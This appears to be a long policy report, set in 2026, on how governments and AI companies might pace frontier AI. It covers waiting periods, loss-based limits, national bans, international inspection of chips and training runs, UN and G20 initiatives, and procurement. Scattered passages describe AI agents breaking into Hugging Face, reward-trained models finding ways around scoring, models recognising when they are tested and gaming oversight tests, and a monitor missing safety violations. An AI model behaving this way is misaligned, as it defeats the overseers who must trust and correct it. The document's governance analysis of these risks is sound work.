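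Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the internet.

He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

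In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlines possible legislation but still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. One of his proposals is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The company could sell the model in the meantime.

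Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

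### How much time these measures buy

Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when it starts training.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model.

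| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place while AI takes over more of the research. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact dates.

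The 2-to-3-day figure also doesn't account for security, the main purpose of Anthropic's delay. Six weeks of security work that prevented a rival from stealing the model would have been useful even if the delay did not slow AI at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, much as Irving recommends.

Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to reach a deal with China. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless Chinese developers also slowed down, the United States could lose its whole lead before it gained the time he wants.

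Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can restrain themselves. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei compared the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's second essay partly answers this, since he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases.

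### OpenAI's limits and the measurement of progress

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. This would be a kind of licensing, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

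They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, following *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. A score of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually report the logarithm of this score, called the loss.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so a small error in setting the limit could matter a great deal.

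Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit, which is that it reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer that found a better method could build a much stronger model while staying below a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity would be lower.

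In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index used by Anthropic. A limit based on loss would have treated them as equally capable.

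Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Rewarding high scores can teach a model to look for ways around the scoring, which may help to explain the Hugging Face break-in. Another difficulty is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic.

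An independent body could make loss scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text, but this would not solve the problem with reinforcement learning, so loss would have to be one measure among several. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking what share of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how a company divides its compute. The first is the most direct indicator of recursive self-improvement.

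### Whether the law can define superintelligence

Critics of a ban argue that legislators cannot define something nobody has built. The British and American bills partly support this criticism, because their definitions differ so much that a system could be illegal in one country and legal in the other.

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by restricting the work that leads to superintelligence. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield propose exempting some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development. They would accept a rule that sometimes counted harmless work because they think missing dangerous work would be worse. Activities that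 use very little compute would hardly matter under this limit.

Companies would try to relabel their research to fit the exemptions, so regulators would need access to the details. Even so, experts could agree much more easily on how many chips a project used than on whether its product was superintelligent.

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

A secret project would need a great deal of compute and the silence of everyone who worked on it. Under the British bill, compute suppliers would have to report suspected offences, and whistleblowers would get confidential channels and immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Developers who reported accidents could also receive lenient treatment. These measures could work well against a company, but a state hiding its own project would be much harder to catch without international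 inspections.

Enforcing a ban or pause by restricting compute would also become less effective as training required less of it. Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more harmless projects. A permanent ban would face this problem indefinitely, whereas a pause of a year or two might end before enforcement became unworkable.

### Whether a pause stores up progress

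Chips and research methods can keep improving during a pause on training larger models. Suppose the available compute doubles every year. After a three-year pause, developers would have eight times as much. If they used all of it at once, their next model could be a sudden leap in capability, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests that this concern is realistic. Postponing one training run while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by much less time than it delays the run. But a pause could cover that research too, and would probably reduce the demand for new chips. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually. In the example, they might let developers double their training compute once a year after the pause, the same rate as without it.

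This objection applies most strongly to a fixed pause with no plan for what happens when it ends. Licensing avoids much of the danger if each approval permits only a small increase in capability.

### Whether research would move to less careful developers

Clause 38 of the British bill covers projects with a substantial part of their technical, computing, operational or organisational work in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might therefore still be covered if it rented a data centre abroad. The bill would not apply if the company moved an entire project overseas, but Britain would then lose the research and the power to inspect it.

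Aguirre wants every country to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Like the GDPR, such a rule would apply to developers wherever they were based. But it would do little to stop a company that used a superintelligence privately or worked for a foreign government.

A ban in the United States would be harder to escape, because a company would have to find enough chips, electricity and staff elsewhere. American export controls could make the chips difficult to obtain. Existing Chinese competitors would be the main remaining risk, since they could keep working and might hire some of the researchers who left.

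### Whether a ban would catch useful AI

Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but that he regards superintelligence as different. His bill would leave most medical software alone, but its list of dangerous skills includes some useful ones. For example, a British security company might train an AI agent to break into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses that need fixing. Deliberately making the agent much better at this could be a crime under clause 7, and the benefits would not be a defence. An agent designed to run a business on its own might raise the same problem, because acquiring money is also on the list.

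The bill requires the precautions in clause 13, but not the offences in clause 7, to be proportionate to the risk. Parliament could fix this by letting a regulator license defensive security work in controlled conditions. The Sanders–Casar bill has an approval process for advanced AI, but its temporary pause would hold back useful new models along with dangerous ones until the new agency was ready. The harm from this delay would depend largely on how quickly Congress funded the agency and how soon it could hire people able to judge the models.

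## Proposals for an international AI agency

A national ban or licence works only as far as that country's law reaches. Many people on both sides of the debate have therefore proposed an international AI agency. Some want it to be a panel of scientists that advises governments, while others want it to have inspectors who could enter a data centre and have a training run stopped.

### Four functions and their models

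| Function | Existing model | What the model does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews published research for governments | Require any policy |
| Standards and audit | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets safety standards and audits national regulators | Ground an aircraft |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons | Impose sanctions |
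| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Runs machines that its member states pay for together | Limit research elsewhere |

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown. But a full round of reports takes five to seven years. A panel working at that speed could have reported on AI just before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and still be writing its next report.

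The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves each country to regulate its own airlines and audits that regulation. Other countries can refuse flights from a country with poor oversight, which gives it a reason to improve. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system, in which an international body would certify countries instead of companies, and its members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

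The IAEA checks each country's declarations of nuclear material with measurements, seals and cameras. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto sanctions, so an AI agency that relied on the Security Council could not act against either of the two leading AI powers.

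An AI version of CERN could give safety researchers as much compute as a leading company has. But CERN publishes its results, and publishing a method for building superintelligence would be dangerous, so the AI laboratory would need much more secrecy.

### Why both camps want an agency

Supporters of faster development have good reasons to want common standards and joint research. Common standards would let a developer that sells in many countries pass one safety test instead of a separate test for each country, and a public laboratory could fund research that private investors neglect. Scientific assessment attracts the widest support because it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

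Precautionary thinkers care more about inspection because joint restraint depends on trust, and few governments would trust a rival whose data centres they could not check.

One agency can serve both camps, as the IAEA does by both promoting and inspecting peaceful nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian uses. An AI treaty could similarly offer compute to countries that accepted inspection. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But an agency that also had to spread AI might be slow to restrict it.

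### The main proposals

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". The agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Altman and his colleagues did not want to stop superintelligence from being built, and thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime. An inspection agency can therefore allow superintelligence to be built, provided that it enforces safety standards rather than a ban.

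In June 2026, Lord Patel suggested to the Lords that international rules would be more likely to succeed if they classified AI by risk, as rules on atomic energy do, instead of treating all algorithms alike (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes four institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and a safety project would give researchers compute and access to advanced models. The difficulties it identifies include that the collaborative might spread dangerous abilities and that the safety project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

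*A New National Purpose* (2023), by the former British politicians Tony Blair and William Hague, proposed that Britain set up a laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI. It would grow into an international effort loosely like CERN and, they hoped, become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the IAEA. Regulators would then have their own experts instead of relying on companies to explain the technology. AISI now does some of this testing, but it is a national body not backed by a treaty.

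*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such work. Because there would be only one team, this would remove the pressure to cut corners on safety described in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It would also give the consortium enormous power, and member states would have to agree on who could give the system orders.

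In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Countries might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of success and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

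In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. Such an organisation could help poorer countries and increase China's influence, but it would not need inspectors or limit training runs.

### How verification would work

Verification starts with finding the AI chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and tip-offs, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Registering only new chips would be easier, and they would soon outnumber the old ones, but the unregistered chips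 could be enough for a secret project even if they were a small share of the world's total.

Developers would then report their training runs. The draft would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. Developers could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

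Next, inspectors would have to find out what the registered chips were doing. At first they would need continuous physical access, though MIRI's researchers hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do much of the monitoring. Shavit (2023) describes one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training run. They rerun short segments of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints from a sample of chips.

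Reinforcement learning is harder for inspectors to detect than ordinary pretraining, because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors who checked only for pretraining could miss the method that Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous.

Inspection could also expose a developer's model weights or best methods, and a government might suspect the inspectors of spying. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. One way to reduce this risk is to rerun the sample of training on on-site computers that both sides have examined, and let the inspectors take away only the result. MIRI's researchers accept that some sensitive information might still leak.

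Responding to a breach could be the hardest step because there might be very little time. An H100 chip can do about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. MIRI's plan starts with diplomacy and sanctions, which usually take longer than that to work, but it also allows countries to escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Destroying the chips in advance would give much more warning, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

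### Comparing chips with nuclear material

Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few organisations can produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A country that could not buy such chips would probably need many years to make its own.

A large training run is easier to find than a bomb's worth of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, about the size of a grapefruit, as enough for a bomb. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 23,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days and would use roughly as much electricity as a small town.

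Unlike plutonium, a finished AI model can be copied in full by a thief who leaves the original in place. A treaty that takes effect only after a dangerous model exists may therefore come too late. Inspectors could still limit how many copies run at once by controlling large data centres.

MIRI's researchers also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability shrinks by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now. Developers could then train models now above the treaty's upper limit with so little compute that they would not have to report them. A single discovery can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of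 about seven.

### Whether AI spreads too easily to inspect

The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin considers it practically impossible to verify a comprehensive ban, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and how easily AI can become part of other systems.

Kozyulin's objection is very strong against a treaty on the use of AI, because no agency could inspect every laptop and office that runs a model. The objection is much weaker against a limit on frontier training, because a small hidden cluster would be too slow. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24 and 400 years to reach 10^26.

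Better training methods will weaken this protection, so MIRI's researchers would also restrict research on those methods, although they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2025 because AI agents now do much more of the research, and governments cannot interview every agent or expect agents to act as whistleblowers.

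An inspection system could work for several years, but probably not for several decades unless governments also controlled research or found better ways to monitor chips, which is a reason to start early.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is evidence that inspectors can police an industry that makes mostly harmless products. Countries declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. The host country can cover equipment and keep inspectors out of areas that would reveal trade secrets, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

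Any member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. Yet in the treaty's first 25 years no country did so, even when it suspected cheating. An accusation can damage relations, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI agency that waited for a government to complain might never use most of its inspection powers.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Its forces later used chemical weapons again, and investigators publicly blamed them. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks. The treaty survived these failures, but if the world failed to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence, it might not get the chance to punish whoever built it.

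### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members may not trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out costly. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a shared fund. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the world has phased out almost 99% of the controlled chemicals.

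Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every country ratifying the change. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, because its compute thresholds would have to fall as training methods improved.

The ozone problem was also easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they had or could develop substitutes. Narrow AI might substitute for superintelligence in medicine, but a government that wants military supremacy would not accept that substitute.

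Atmospheric measurements also helped with enforcement. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell. Software leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so someone has to check it at the data centre.

### Talks at the United Nations

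The UN has so far created bodies to assess AI and discuss its governance. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports that the General Assembly set up two in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member countries can take part in the Dialogue.

In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or because of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The following month, it published a preliminary report at the first Dialogue in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations and increased harm to women and children. These are important problems, but a panel that covers them all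 has less time for superintelligence.

The Dialogue brought in many new countries. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the participants had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. GDN Online reports that the Dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty.

On 21 September, more than 20 leaders urged UN members to consider creating a stronger body, which could set common standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It would combine ICAO's function with part of the IAEA's. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not on the list at its launch, according to Le Monde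 Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also said AI should not advance faster than people's ability to control its safety. If governments enforced that principle, they would in effect be limiting the pace of AI development.

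Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade countries to agree. One candidate for the job has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that buyers of AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A small country could use this power without waiting for a treaty. It might protect a bank from a faulty agent, but it would not protect anyone from a superintelligence running in another country.

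### The Paris Call and the network of AI institutes

France brought governments and companies together on 9 November to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries among the first signatories, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

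The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of non-sensitive results. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which is valuable because a loss of control could begin before a model is on sale. They also agree to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes it easy for a reluctant company to refuse.

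In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration is also more cautious about institutions than the September call, since its signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles to access markets. If governments required this, the Paris Call would work more like ICAO's standards.

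The Paris Call relies partly on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the United States and Britain but not China. Members compare methods so that test results mean the same thing in different countries. Inspectors would need such methods, but each institute has only the access its own government or companies give it.

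### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposed compact would come out of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In September he announced that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). His government has put this ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

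The four guardrails are still principles, and each would need more detail before anyone could check it.

| Guardrail | What countries would still have to agree |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Tests of human oversight that a model cannot recognise and game |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, and a deadline for reporting it |
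| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A right to examine unreleased models, and who appoints the experts |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Security standards for model weights and rules on who may use dangerous abilities |

Of the four guardrails, the one on independent checks is the closest to inspection. None of them limits capability or forbids superintelligence, so a developer could satisfy all four and keep building. But if countries took the first guardrail literally, a developer would have to stop unless it could show that people would be able to intervene, much as the precautionary argument requires.

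The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That would help governments without a testing institute, though AISI would advise them rather than inspect on behalf of an international body.

### Who can inspect or enforce

None of these initiatives has the power to inspect a developer against its will or to punish a breach.

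| Initiative | United States and China | Closest thing to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both are UN members | Scientists assess the evidence available to them |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Both could join | Independent oversight, if countries agree to it |
| Paris Call | Neither was among the first signatories | Voluntary outside evaluation |
| Network of AI institutes | Only the United States was a founding member | Shared testing methods |
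| Manchester Compact | Both are in the G20 | Independent checks, if countries agree to them |

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of them. It can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, but only to enforce EU law. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, has an AI treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. Britain signed it in 2024. According to Hansard, when Lord Clement-Jones asked in June whether Britain would now champion binding obligations, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the treaty left countries broad discretion over how to carry it out.

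Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The break-ins of 2026 have so far led to declarations and new talks, but not inspections.

MIRI's researchers suggest building up to a full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could be part of that first stage.

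## Public investment and government procurement of AI

Governments can influence AI without a treaty by investing in it and buying it. Paying for research and compute or buying shares in AI companies adds to supply, while procurement adds to demand. Most of this spending speeds up AI development, but governments can also fund safety work and attach safety conditions to what they buy.

### Funding supply and creating demand

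Research grants and free time on public supercomputers support work regardless of its results, so the government bears the loss if the work fails. If the government buys shares in the company doing the work, taxpayers get part of the profit if it succeeds. The US Commerce Department takes a minority stake in companies as a condition of some chip research funding, according to NIST, the department's standards agency.

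Many hardware start-ups can build a prototype but cannot find a buyer for the first full-scale version, a gap often called the "valley of death". Lord Stirrup, a former chief of the defence staff, told the Lords in January 2026 that good ideas in defence procurement go to die there (Hansard). A government that buys early pays for results, which gives the company revenue and gives later customers evidence that the product works.

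### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a buyer's binding promise to purchase a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a set standard. Suppose a government promises to buy 1,000 AI servers at £100,000 each if they reach a certain speed. Developing the servers would cost a start-up £60 million, and making each one would cost £20,000.

| Outcome | Government | Start-up |
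|---|---|---|
| The servers reach the standard | Pays £100 million and gets 1,000 servers | Earns £20 million after all its costs |
| The servers fall short | Pays nothing | Loses the £60 million it spent on development |

On these figures, the project is worth starting only if the company sees at least a 75% chance of success. If success would also bring £40 million of profit from other customers, a 50% chance is enough.

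The promise has to be binding. Once the company had spent its £60 million on development, a government that had made no binding promise could offer just £30,000 a server. The company would accept, because that covers the cost of making one, but it would never recover the £60 million. A company that expected this would not start development. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses the commitment as a solution to it.

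The company bears the technical risk, so it still needs investors. The government risks choosing the wrong standard. By the time the servers arrive, faster ones may be on sale, or the supplier may have built them to score well on the benchmark even if they do badly on real work.

In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Ten years later, *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that companies had developed three vaccines, and that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Reviewers for The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals* saw obvious ways to check how robust the estimates were. The immunisation figure also doesn't show how many children would have received a vaccine without the commitment.

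The scheme is better evidence about nearly finished products than about new inventions. Snyder (2011) explains that the organisers were first interested in malaria but switched to pneumococcal vaccines, partly because these were already in late development and could bring quick results. In their 2022 paper, Kremer and colleagues found that the best design for a commitment depends strongly on how far along the product is. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) reviewed the pneumococcal scheme and America's Covid-19 vaccine programme in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. They see strong promise in such commitments but think governments need to complement them with other measures.

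### Making safety a condition of purchase

A buyer could put a safety standard in the same contract as the performance standard. For example, a government could promise to buy an AI agent for handling benefit claims only if it passed AISI tests that the supplier had not seen. The tests might check that the agent stayed within its permissions and stopped when told to. The supplier would pay for the safety work and have a reason to do it early.

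Some faults appear only in use, so the government might hold back a quarter of the price for a year. But if the supplier lost that money whenever something went wrong, it would have a reason to hide incidents. The contract should therefore penalise late reporting more heavily than the incident itself.

Safety is much harder to measure than the speed of a chip. A supplier that earns money by passing a test will train its models to pass it, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that special hardware could let developers prove that a model had passed certain safety evaluations without revealing their secrets. A buyer could then check the claim, though the evaluations might still be poor.

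A government could also use a commitment to encourage new safety products. For example, it could promise £50 million for the first monitoring system to miss known safety violations in fewer than 2% of a secret collection of transcripts. GPT-6.2 Astra missed them in 19% of transcripts in AISI's test. The government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. Grants are better suited to developing a method for controlling superintelligence, because nobody is close to finishing one, as with a malaria vaccine in 2003, and nobody could write a reliable test for it.

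### The British case for buying AI

In 2023, Blair and Hague proposed an Advanced Procurement Agency in addition to their joint laboratory. It would look for public problems that new technology might solve, buy promising products and manage the first trials. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. Its 50 recommendations covered compute, data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in public services. Clifford advised departments to look out for useful AI, pilot it quickly and expand what worked.

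A year later, the government reported that it had completed 38 of the 50 actions. By then AI was assisting with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The overall count also gives a small administrative change the same weight as a new supercomputer.

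The government has also changed how it buys AI. It designed "accelerator" tenders to produce regional-scale products within six months, and created a single point of contact for companies in its Incubator for AI. But Lord Ranger, a co-founder of an alliance of more than 200 small British AI companies, told the Lords in February that they could not win government contracts, according to Hansard.

A newer scheme addresses some of their complaints. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes four competitions, launched in August 2026, for products ready for their first real-world trials. One is for technology that tests the security of AI agents. Companies keep their intellectual property and can receive some money upfront. Upfront payment helps start-ups with little cash but moves part of the risk back to the taxpayer.

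### What the money has bought so far

| Instrument | Public money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | £2 billion | Capacity rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025; the target is another twentyfold by 2030 |
| Sovereign AI, a state venture fund | Up to £500 million, plus £60 million in the 2026 Budget | Support for 11 start-ups by the end of July 2026, including shares in five |
| Advance market commitment for AI chips | £150 million | Contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies |
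| Procurement competitions for start-ups | Up to £100 million | Four competitions launched |

The headline spending totals overlap. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promises over £1.1 billion, most of it for a £750 million supercomputer, and that £750 million includes the £150 million for the chip commitment. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* notes that another £750 million is for a different supercomputer, in Edinburgh.

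British public computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs, according to an infographic version of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. Much of the growth came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip did about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the machine would need about 14 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. At twenty times that capacity, the run would take three weeks. Even in 2030, British public compute could support serious research on large models but would probably be well behind that of the leading companies.

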